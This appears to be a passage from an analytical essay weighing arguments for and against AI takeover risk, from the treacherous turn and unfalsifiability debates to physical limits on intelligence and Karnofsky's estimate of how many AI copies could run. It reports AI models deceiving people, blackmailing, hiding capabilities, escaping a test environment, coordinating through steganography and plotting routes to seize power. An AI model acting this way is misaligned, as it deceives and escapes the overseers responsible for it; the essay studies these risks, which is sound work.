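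A sceptical theist who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death has no basis for deciding whether to help. If unknown goods might require any amount of suffering, they may require this child's. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn leads to a similar paralysis about machines. If an AI can hide both its goals and its intelligence, a dangerous one may already exist. He wonders whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a program that won a television quiz show, might be waiting for the right time to act.

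This leaves a dilemma. One option is to treat the suspicion of Watson as absurd and give up or revise the idea that led to it. People constantly rely on technology that has worked before, even though, as the philosopher David Hume pointed out, past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Testing would then be a reasonable way to establish that an AI is safe. The other option is to accept that Bostrom is right to take such possibilities seriously, in which case he isn't worried enough. People should then stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. They couldn't even defend AI by citing its benefits, since those might be part of the deception.

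Danaher doesn't choose between the two options, but he thinks one difference between God and AI favours the more alarming one. Believers hold that God made everything, so everything in the world is some evidence of his intentions, whereas people would see a boxed AI only in an artificial setting. He concludes that the field has to decide how likely a possibility must be before it deserves weight in the argument.

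### Testing for concealment

The dilemma is less severe than it looks because good behaviour can still be weak evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an unsafe AI would be to pass the test by pretending. Suppose that before the test an AI is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that a safe AI always passes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives these results.

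| Chance that an unsafe AI would pass | Chance that an AI that has passed is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

Passing gives the testers no information only in the last row, where every unsafe AI would successfully pretend to be safe. Bostrom says that an AI may do this, but it doesn't follow that every AI belongs in that row. Watson clearly does not, because nothing suggests that it had goals of its own or any idea what its engineers were thinking.

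Sceptical theists don't say what God's hidden reasons are or when anyone might discover them. The treacherous turn is a much more specific hypothesis. It specifies why the AI would pretend, what it would have to know (that people are testing it), and when it would stop. It therefore predicts that the AI will behave differently when it believes that nobody can catch it, and researchers can check this by arranging situations in which the AI believes that. Repeating one test many times helps less, because an AI that recognises the test can pretend every time.

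Researchers have already caught AI systems hiding things. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers had it ask a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. According to Hogarth, the model told the testers that it should conceal that it was one and make up an excuse, and then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model lied to complete an assigned task, so this is evidence that it could deceive, but not that it had a secret long-term goal. Anthropic came closer to testing for the treacherous turn when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and saw more misbehaviour in some tests.

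Bostrom foresaw that programmers might monitor an AI's internal workings, and answered that a smart enough AI would suspect this and "adjust its thinking accordingly". An AI might briefly think of deceiving people before it learns to hide such thoughts, but he suggests that it could learn to do so quickly. Danaher's complaint is strongest here, because if Bostrom is right, no monitoring result could count as evidence that the AI is safe.

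An AI that could never be caught would have to know every method its watchers might use, which is close to omniscience. A real system would probably have to start deceiving people before it was very good at deception, so a careful search that finds nothing in today's systems is somewhat reassuring. The same result would be less reassuring for a system far more capable than the people and programs checking it. Danaher's two options therefore apply at different levels of capability. Ordinary testing is reasonable for Watson, but clean test results would be a poor reason to give a much more capable system control of anything vital.

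### The charge that the case for doom can't be tested

Matthew Barnett had earlier argued from GPT-4 that human values were easier to specify than people had feared. In November 2025 he made a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written with two co-founders of his AI company, Mechanize. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a theory that no observation could refute. The three co-founders have an interest in the matter, since critics, as they say at the start of the essay, think their company's work will destroy the world.

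Barnett and colleagues criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals contains a conversation between two aliens and a series of scenes about an invented company, but almost no research on real systems. Barnett and colleagues ask only that a theory about how training shapes AI predict something about the systems that exist before superintelligence, and they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

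The book's online companion lists misbehaviour by real systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, flattery by ChatGPT and a period when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares present these cases as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are all too human. They are probably right that the list doesn't show anything alien, but human drives aren't very reassuring either. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answers that if AIs had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than keeping Germans from embracing Nazism would have been.

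Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair. People know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, but they have no such experience with superintelligent machines. Training also makes friendliness less informative, just as the cookies would be less informative if the coworker would be fired for not bringing them. But this is again a matter of degree, as in the table.

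Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has done badly. S.K. denies that the theory predicts this, because no present AI could survive without people, so none would gain anything by killing them. That is a reasonable answer, but it removes one of the few tests that anyone could run today, which is Barnett and colleagues' complaint.

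Defenders of the risk argument often reply that it can be easier to predict where a process will end than how it will get there. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in 10¹⁸. Physicists know this from measuring the decay of huge numbers of atoms, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. In other cases, someone who can predict the end can also predict steps along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth next year can say where it should be next month.

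Another reply is that the optimists are in the same position, because if both sides expect AI to behave well until it becomes very powerful, years of good behaviour can't favour either. That would be correct if the optimists predicted nothing else, but Barnett and colleagues also expect a long middle stage in which AI is hard to control but can't take over, rather like Microsoft today. They expect people to notice problems during this stage and fix them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such fixes to fail once an AI could defeat humanity. The two sides could therefore test their views on middle-stage systems by checking whether a fix made at one level of capability still works at the next.

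Misbehaviour by AI wouldn't by itself settle the dispute. In the forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one participant recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Reward hacking was known before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI, so finding more of it does little to confirm his particular theory. The attack on Hugging Face is more significant because so many agents cooperated in it, but they were still mainly trying to get better scores.

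*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* largely accepts the charge. Pessimists can dismiss the evidence of a well-behaved model by saying that future systems will be different or that the model may be deceiving everyone. Researchers might one day rule out deception by learning to read a network's internal workings, but that is "a very high bar" and wouldn't show that future systems will be similar. According to the post, people's estimates of the risk depend mostly on their starting assumptions. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of doom, as Yudkowsky and Soares are, but a much weaker reason to distrust someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and says that the number is unstable.

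### The comparison with religious prophecy

Barnett and colleagues call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares "more theology than science" because it uses parables and long chains of reasoning to describe ultrapowerful beings that don't exist. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss them simply by calling them religious leaders. Thelot (2026) is less careful in *The AI Apocalypse*, comparing warnings about AI with millenarian prophecy, the belief that a cataclysm will destroy a corrupt world and bring in a perfect one. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world and concludes that the similarity makes the warnings about AI less relevant to policy.

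The similarity is looser than Thelot suggests. In millenarian prophecy, the cataclysm leads to paradise. People who fear extinction from AI don't expect anything good to follow it, and they want to prevent it. Thelot gets both the cataclysm and the paradise by combining their fears with the hopes of people who expect AI to bring abundance and eternal life.

Even a close resemblance wouldn't show that the warnings were false. Thelot's own outline of an apocalyptic story includes an approaching asteroid, which scientists divert at the last second in place of divine intervention. A correct warning about a real asteroid would fit that outline, and if astronomers had seen the asteroid, a government would be foolish to ignore the warning because it resembled the story.

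The failed prophecies justify some caution, because they show that people are prone to believe they live in the last days. A new prediction of the end therefore needs better support than its author's confidence. But most of the prophecies on the list came from religious tradition, and their failure is weak evidence against a prediction based on how AI systems learn. The list is also bound to contain only failures, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

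O'Sullivan makes a more political version of the charge. He compares the early work on superintelligence to "medieval theology", and argues that companies now use talk of godlike machines to attract money and avoid scrutiny of the harm they already do. He may well be right about some companies, and their warnings deserve the same suspicion as any other statement that helps to sell a product. But Muehlhauser and Helm published the Golem Genie three years before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI's marketing can't explain where the idea came from. O'Sullivan also grants that the abstract work clarified questions about control and long-term risk.

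## Physical and practical limits on what intelligence can achieve

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Milton Mueller argues that no machine could be all-powerful, because computation has physical limits and a machine needs energy, equipment and supply chains to act on anything it works out. Other critics add that chaos makes much of the future unpredictable, that a lot of knowledge comes only from experiments, and that any AI would have rivals.

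These limits are real, but they take effect at different levels of ability. A limit slightly above human ability would stop AI from getting far ahead of people, while one far above it would rule out a godlike AI but still allow a machine that people couldn't compete with.

### Energy and matter

Mueller cites two limits on computation. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information, a single yes or no, releases at least this much energy as heat:

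*kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Hans Bremermann calculated that a mass *m* can process at most *mc*²/*h* bits per second, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. This is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram.

Present machines are far from both limits. A leading AI chip of 2022 performed about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip used more than 200,000 times Landauer's minimum energy. Newer chips are more efficient, but by far less than that factor. The 2022 chip falls short of Bremermann's limit by more than thirty powers of ten.

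Human brains are probably far from the physical limits on computation too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain. Those based on synapses and neuron firing rates range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, while applying Landauer's principle to the brain's energy use gives 10²² to 10²³. If the synapse estimates are right, at least 100,000 times as much computation would be physically possible on the same energy.

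The limits do rule some things out. The largest estimate in the collection, for simulating the random motion of the brain's molecules, is 10⁴³ operations per second. If each operation erased only one bit, the simulation would take about 3 × 10²² watts, more than 100,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Playing chess by examining every possible game is also impossible, because there are roughly 10¹²⁰ games, and by Bremermann's formula a computer with the mass of the Earth could have processed only about 10⁹² bits in the planet's history. But chess programs that examine a tiny fraction of the possible games have been better than the best humans since 1997.

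Limits that depend on unproved mathematics are less secure than those that depend on physics. Many computer scientists used to assume that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-discovered refutation of this assumption, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result doesn't make 3-SAT easy or settle whether P equals NP, but it shows that an argument about what no machine could compute may be mistaken.

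### Prediction and chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew the exact state of the world and could calculate the entire future from it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no mind could know the present exactly, because every instrument has limited precision and quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Small errors about the present hardly matter in many systems, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess.

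Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every *d* days. If the measurements start with an error *e*, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, then it lasts for

*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days

With *d* = 2, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days (2 × log₂(1,000)). Pinball becomes unpredictable much faster. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces.

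| Measurements become more precise by a factor of | Extra days of weather forecast | Extra bounces of pinball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.9 | 8.6 |

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the table suggests, because errors in its smallest features grow fastest. If the first halving of the error extended the forecast by two days, the next by one day, the next by half a day, and so on, no amount of precision would extend it by more than four days in total. Meteorologists used this kind of reasoning to put the limit on forecasts at roughly two weeks.

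*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week figure. It adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make the model's forecasts match the weather that followed. The forecasts then stayed useful for up to 27.5 days. Nobody could do this for a real forecast, since it requires knowing how the weather turned out. The same starting conditions helped a second AI model much less, so some of the adjustments were probably correcting GraphCast's own faults. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), which uses a version of GraphCast with a coarse one-degree grid, cautions that its findings apply only to large-scale weather. The limit may be longer than two weeks, but neither paper's results suggest that there is no limit.

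AI has made hurricane forecasts considerably better within this limit. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain that previously took about a decade. According to Lowry (2026), a hurricane specialist, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by early September the model had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of where storms would go, by as much as 30 percent at five days, but had only matched its forecasts of how strong they would be. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

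DeepMind's extra day of forecasting is far from omniscience, but its model gained that day by using regularities in the atmosphere that experts had missed for decades. Forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength depended mainly on very detailed data. DeepMind's model uses data 100 times coarser than traditional models do, and its developers don't fully understand why it works so well. This gives us reason to doubt that humans have already found most of the patterns worth finding.

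### Acting without a precise forecast

Chaos makes some stories about superintelligence impossible. In one described by AI Impacts, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan that, because the chain would pass through too many chaotic systems. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries depend on such a story.

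*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects to the general argument on the grounds that if chaos made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. Humans can plan because they can often control or avoid what they can't predict. A double pendulum, made of one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright. Similarly, people who can't forecast next month's rain can still repair their roofs.

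Pinball also illustrates why a real limit on prediction is weak evidence of an equally low limit on skill. A critic in a discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that Heninger showed only that the ball is unpredictable when nobody is playing, which doesn't reveal how good a player could be. AI Impacts accepts that a machine could beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

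Chaos may limit manipulation more seriously. AI Impacts argues that chaotic activity among neurons would make even a perfect copy of someone's brain diverge from the original in about a second, so a machine couldn't test sentences on the copy until it found one that worked. But its *Chaos in Humans* (2023) also says that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. And a manipulator who doesn't need any particular victim can rely on averages. If one person in a hundred falls for a trick, a machine that tries it on 10,000 people can expect about 100 successes without knowing who they will be. Chaos therefore leaves a machine little room to surpass humans at precisely controlling a chosen individual, but much more room to surpass them at influencing a crowd.

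### Knowledge that has to come from experiments

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but he thinks these machines would fail to take over the world even if they tried. In *2023* (2026), an essay named after the year he formed this view, he defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data and argues that it is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". He imagines a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He doubts that the child would invent all of modern science, because so much of it depends on observations that nobody had yet made.

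In his other thought experiment, rain is about to start falling on a dry planet. He asks whether a superintelligent AI could look at a map and predict exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years. He thinks it couldn't, because no calculation is faster than letting the water flow and seeing where it ends up. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

A superintelligence couldn't predict every river on the planet, but that limit is a poor guide to what it could do. A reader who commented on the essay points out that such prediction is vastly harder than anything people do for a living. The machines that print the most advanced computer chips are among the most complicated equipment in existence, and people build them without solving problems like Ball's. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a published reply, also accepts computational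 irreducibility but says that a machine needs only to handle complex systems better than people do.

Ball is more persuasive about experiments. In the reply's example, 10,000 copies of an AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a human, would do about 274 years of thinking in a day, but a cell culture would still grow for only one day. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, of which researchers spend four thinking and six waiting for results from laboratories and patients. If AI did the thinking 100,000 times faster, those four years would shrink to about 20 minutes, but the project would still take six years. If the AI also chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project would take three. Ball wants automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments at once. These would relax the limit he describes, but a five-year survival study would still take five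 years.

The reply also suggests that many discoveries could be made by connecting results already published in different fields. Google's method of ranking web pages, for example, adapted an idea from the study of academic citations. This is plausible, and a machine that had read everything would be well placed to make such connections. But another of the reply's examples supports Ball's side. Drugs like Ozempic go back to research on Gila monster venom as a treatment for diabetes, and the weight loss was a complete surprise that could only be discovered by giving the drug to people.

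Mathematics hardly has this bottleneck. In fields like it, a system can try an idea, learn that it is wrong and try another without waiting for anything outside the computer. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample. A formal version of the counterexample passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

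Hurricane forecasting is somewhere in between. DeepMind trained its model partly on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, and new records arrive only as fast as storms occur. People also have to act on the forecasts. Lowry explains that the National Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid forecasts that swing back and forth, because officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's track errors were much lower than the centre's, but its early forecasts shifted far more.

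Experiments and institutions hold some abilities near the human level, while others can advance much faster. Programming and hacking are like mathematics, because an agent quickly finds out whether its code works or its attack has succeeded. Medicine and new materials depend much more on the physical world. Ball has good reason to reject Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that goes from present knowledge to fully developed nanotechnology almost overnight, but people could still be at risk from abilities that an AI can test on computers.

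### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Ball also argues that much of the world's knowledge isn't on the internet. His example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Some of its knowledge is secret by law, and some exists only in the combined experience of employees, none of whom knows the whole process. Ball traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge scattered through an economy.

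The published reply lists ways to obtain secrets, such as hacking, bribery and tricking employees. Soviet intelligence had at least eight spies in the Manhattan Project, and in 2025 nine TSMC engineers were caught after taking more than 1,000 photos of confidential chip-making diagrams. People also give secrets away, as when Samsung engineers leaked source code and meeting notes to ChatGPT within three weeks of being allowed to use it.

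These cases show that secrecy is a weak barrier, but photographs of diagrams don't contain the skill that Ball says nobody can write down. The Soviet Union had excellent spies and still needed years of industrial effort to build a bomb. An AI could acquire unwritten knowledge the way a new employee does, by working in the factory and seeing what goes wrong, and companies may well invite it to. This limit therefore keeps AI close to human ability at first, but weakens as people put AI to work in more places.

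Ball lists four obstacles to an AI takeover: the need for capital, the difficulty of predicting complex systems, hidden knowledge, and institutions with human oversight. He sensibly relies on their combination. If an AI had an 80 percent chance of overcoming each obstacle, and the chances were independent, it would overcome all four only about 41 percent of the time. But the chances probably aren't independent. Money can buy information and equipment, and an AI that is good at deceiving people could more easily raise money and get past overseers. Ball concludes that AI existential risk is "highly unlikely", and the obstacles he describes don't justify much more confidence than that.

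### Energy, equipment and other people's hands

Mueller uses control of the weather as an example of something intelligence alone can't achieve. DeepMind's model could predict the path of the storm Isaias but couldn't change it. AI Impacts notes that people can influence weather a little by seeding clouds, and that controlling it would mean adjusting the intervention every day as new errors grew. That would take aircraft, fuel, instruments and crews, however good the calculations were.

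Influencing the weather on purpose requires either large interventions or extremely good measurements, and both need hardware. Because weather is chaotic, a tiny push in the right place can eventually have enormous effects, but the machine would have to know which push to make. If the push is smaller than the errors in its measurements, the machine can't predict what difference the push will make.

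Present AI is tightly limited by its dependence on people for electricity and chips. Unlike Landauer's principle, which is a law of physics, this limit depends on who operates the equipment. Human leaders don't generate power or drive lorries themselves either. They pay, persuade or command other people to do it, and a machine might do the same.

Some early evidence suggests that AI agents can acquire resources. The reply to Ball describes ROME, an agent from researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, which got out of its test environment in March 2026 and used idle processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Another agent, Truth Terminal, accumulated more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media. These sums are small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a modern chip factory can cost, so the two cases don't show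 that agents can acquire an industry.

An AI may not have to acquire energy and equipment by stealth. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, another answer to Ball, describes a hypothetical future in which people have already put AI in charge of factories, laboratories, infrastructure and armed forces. Ball imagines a version of Claude so embedded in American infrastructure that people could hardly picture life without it. Mueller's point about energy and equipment would still be true in that future, but the AI would already have both.

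### Rivals

An AI might also fail to dominate because other AIs prevent it. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread among too many people and organisations for one system to get far ahead of everyone else. Recent events give his view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the assumption about 3-SAT within the same month. DeepMind has released its hurricane models for anyone to build on, and according to Lowry, its European competitors have found a correction that cut their own AI model's errors on storm strength to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

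How much a lead matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If abilities double every year, a system six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival, by whatever measure is doubling. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Rivals are therefore good protection if AI abilities rise slowly, but not if they rise very fast. The need to run experiments and build factories would slow the rise in many fields, which supports Hanson's case, but it would do less to slow an AI whose main work was improving software.

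*What if superintelligence is just weak* says that Hanson's argument is about how quickly and widely AI power spreads, and doesn't show that its spread would be safe. Unaligned systems might cooperate with each other, and an AI assigned to monitor others might join them instead. They could coordinate through steganography, hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. The July attack on Hugging Face makes such cooperation harder to dismiss, but the agents that cooperated in it had the same developer and were taking the same kind of test, so the attack is weak evidence about systems whose developers compete and whose goals conflict.

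Even real competition would protect people only if some of the strong competitors were on their side. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that humans could fill that role with help from narrower AI systems. According to AI Impacts, they cite evidence from Sweden that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and infer that intelligence matters less in jobs that involve long-term decisions. AI Impacts thinks extra intelligence may help less in such jobs but doubts that the advantage falls close to zero. Chief executives may also owe their positions to charm or connections, which a machine could have too.

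Mueller and Ball are right that no machine could be omnipotent or omniscient. But these limits would not necessarily protect people from a machine that was merely more capable than they are, because most of the limits apply to people too. For example, chaos limits how far ahead either side can predict the course of a conflict, but a side that can predict one day further than its opponent still has an advantage.

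## How much power a takeover would require

To take over, AI systems would need only enough power to overcome the people and machines that opposed them. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that this might not take superintelligence, because AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat everyone on Earth if there were enough of them.

### Karnofsky's estimate

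Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reason to other essays, so this essay is relevant only to step 4 of the risk argument. In his scenario, each system can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer, and no more.

Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it could run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapts his figures from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which compared AI's computing needs with those of brains and evolution to forecast when AI would transform the world.

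1. Training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 300 million years.
5. The developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each.

These copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one, and would equal about 6 percent of the world's five billion working-age people. Karnofsky expects their number to grow, because they could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation.

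The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long the training took. According to *Counting AGIs*, 100 days is a common length. Computers that performed 10³⁰ operations in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

### How the inputs have changed

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. By Karnofsky's division, that much computation could run only about 160,000 copies of a system that size for a year. But Epoch AI finds that training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10³⁰ operations would come less than five years after Grok 4. *Counting AGIs*, which allows for a shortage of electricity, predicts a run of that size in 2034.

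Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run an AI, 10¹⁴ operations per second, has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. On a set of software tasks, it uses between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. Averaged over the eight hours, that is between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so Karnofsky's figure is plausible but towards the high end.

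Epoch AI also counts the workers directly, starting from its estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Dividing that by the token counts from the software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing it by the 240,000 tokens that a person might think through in a working day gives 80 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These figures cover only tasks that GPT-5 could do, which in 2025 excluded much of what people do for a living.

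Cotra's report was most wrong about progress in training methods. It implied that effective computation, which combines more hardware with better methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the actual growth has been 10.7-fold a year. Faster progress makes human-level AI likely to arrive sooner, but it could also mean fewer copies. If developers could train the system with a hundredth of the computation and each copy cost as much to run as before, they could run 3 million copies instead of 300 million. The number would stay the same only if running costs also fell a hundredfold. Those costs seem to be falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023.

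Developers have also acquired far more hardware. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If its 7 million digital workers increased at the same rate, roughly fourfold a year, there would be 300 million of them in under three years. Karnofsky's total therefore looks reasonable for around 2030, though it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

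### From a large population to a takeover

Three hundred million remote workers wouldn't control anything if people could switch them off. Karnofsky thinks they would first need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. They might get people to rent it for them through persuasion, payment or blackmail. They might also stay on a company's servers and pretend to do its work. If people had already put AI in charge of drones and other weapons, the AIs could defend territory openly or make a deal with a government.

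In his view, keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't remove the danger, because a single system that escaped could make money, rent computers and copy itself. There would be plenty of hardware for it to try to access, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing probably takes place outside the leading developers.

Grace points out that the share of machine thinking that goes into gaining power matters, as well as the total. Even a small share could be a lot. If 1 percent of 300 million copies of an AI system worked on a takeover, they would be about as numerous as the US armed forces.

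Karnofsky's argument depends more on coordination. He dismisses the idea that rival AIs would keep each other in check, because he has already assumed that they all want to overthrow humanity and will work together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that AIs can cooperate in this way without permission. But if half the world's AIs stayed loyal, people would have as many on their side as against them. The estimate shows that a takeover wouldn't require a godlike machine, but it doesn't establish that the AIs would unite against people.

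### Three routes and the abilities they assume

A takeover through a sudden technological breakthrough would require the most extreme abilities. In Bostrom's version, which Karnofsky summarises, an AI improves its own design until it far surpasses people at research, hacking and persuasion, then develops weapons it can build quickly and cheaply. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a leap entirely plausible. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page in their book's online companion, they compare it to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb.

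The atomic bomb surprised newspaper readers, but not the people who built it. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, as Grace notes, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A large population of AIs might supply the hundred thousand minds, but it would still need factories and time for experiments.

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is slower. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. AI in Context, which made a video version, lists Sable's abilities with quotations from the book. Sable has long-term memory and thinks better the more machines it uses. It runs on 200,000 chips at once, like that many brains sharing their memories, and reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. In sixteen hours it has over a trillion thoughts, which would take a person fourteen thousand years if each were worth one English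 word.

Sable uses these abilities mostly to avoid attention. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but holds back to hide how capable it is. It also chooses its thoughts so that the next round of training reinforces the ones it wants to keep. Later it builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and the story goes on to include a global pandemic.

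Some of this has become less fanciful now that AI has settled long-standing mathematical problems such as the local smoothing conjecture. It did so without taking over the world, so brilliance at mathematics is clearly not enough for a takeover. Sable's concealment matters more. AI in Context's video shows Sable reasoning in words and running as many separate copies, and suggests that a scaled-up version of present technology might be dangerous enough. That may be true, but an AI that reasons in words leaves a record its developers can search, so this version of Sable would have more trouble hiding its plans.

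Barnett and colleagues' complaint that the book lacks evidence also applies to this story, which takes up one of the book's three parts. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also in the online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares call the story one illustration among many and say that their case rests on the book's earlier arguments. They think the details hardly matter because almost every path ends the same way. But a large number of paths is alarming only if no single defence blocks most of them. Preventing models from leaving their developers' computers, for example, would block every path that begins with an escape.

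In the third route, people gradually lose power as AI replaces them, without any AI escaping or plotting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens, and taxes on AI profits could put many more governments in that position.

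Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice this drift and try to stop it, each remedy can create a new weakness. For instance, if the state supports everyone who has lost their income, citizens depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that have grown rich from AI can also spend money to influence laws and public opinion. The drift can continue even if no AI system wants power and each one does the job its owner assigned.

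| Route | Abilities assumed | Must AI seek power? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden breakthrough | Research and engineering far beyond the best humans | Yes | Experiments and factories take time |
| Sable | Superhuman thinking and very good concealment | Yes | Developers may catch it early |
| Gradual loss of control | Ability to replace people in most jobs | No | People may fight back successfully |

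The gradual route requires less brilliance than the others but a wider range of skills, because if AI replaced only programmers, governments would still depend on everyone else as much as before.

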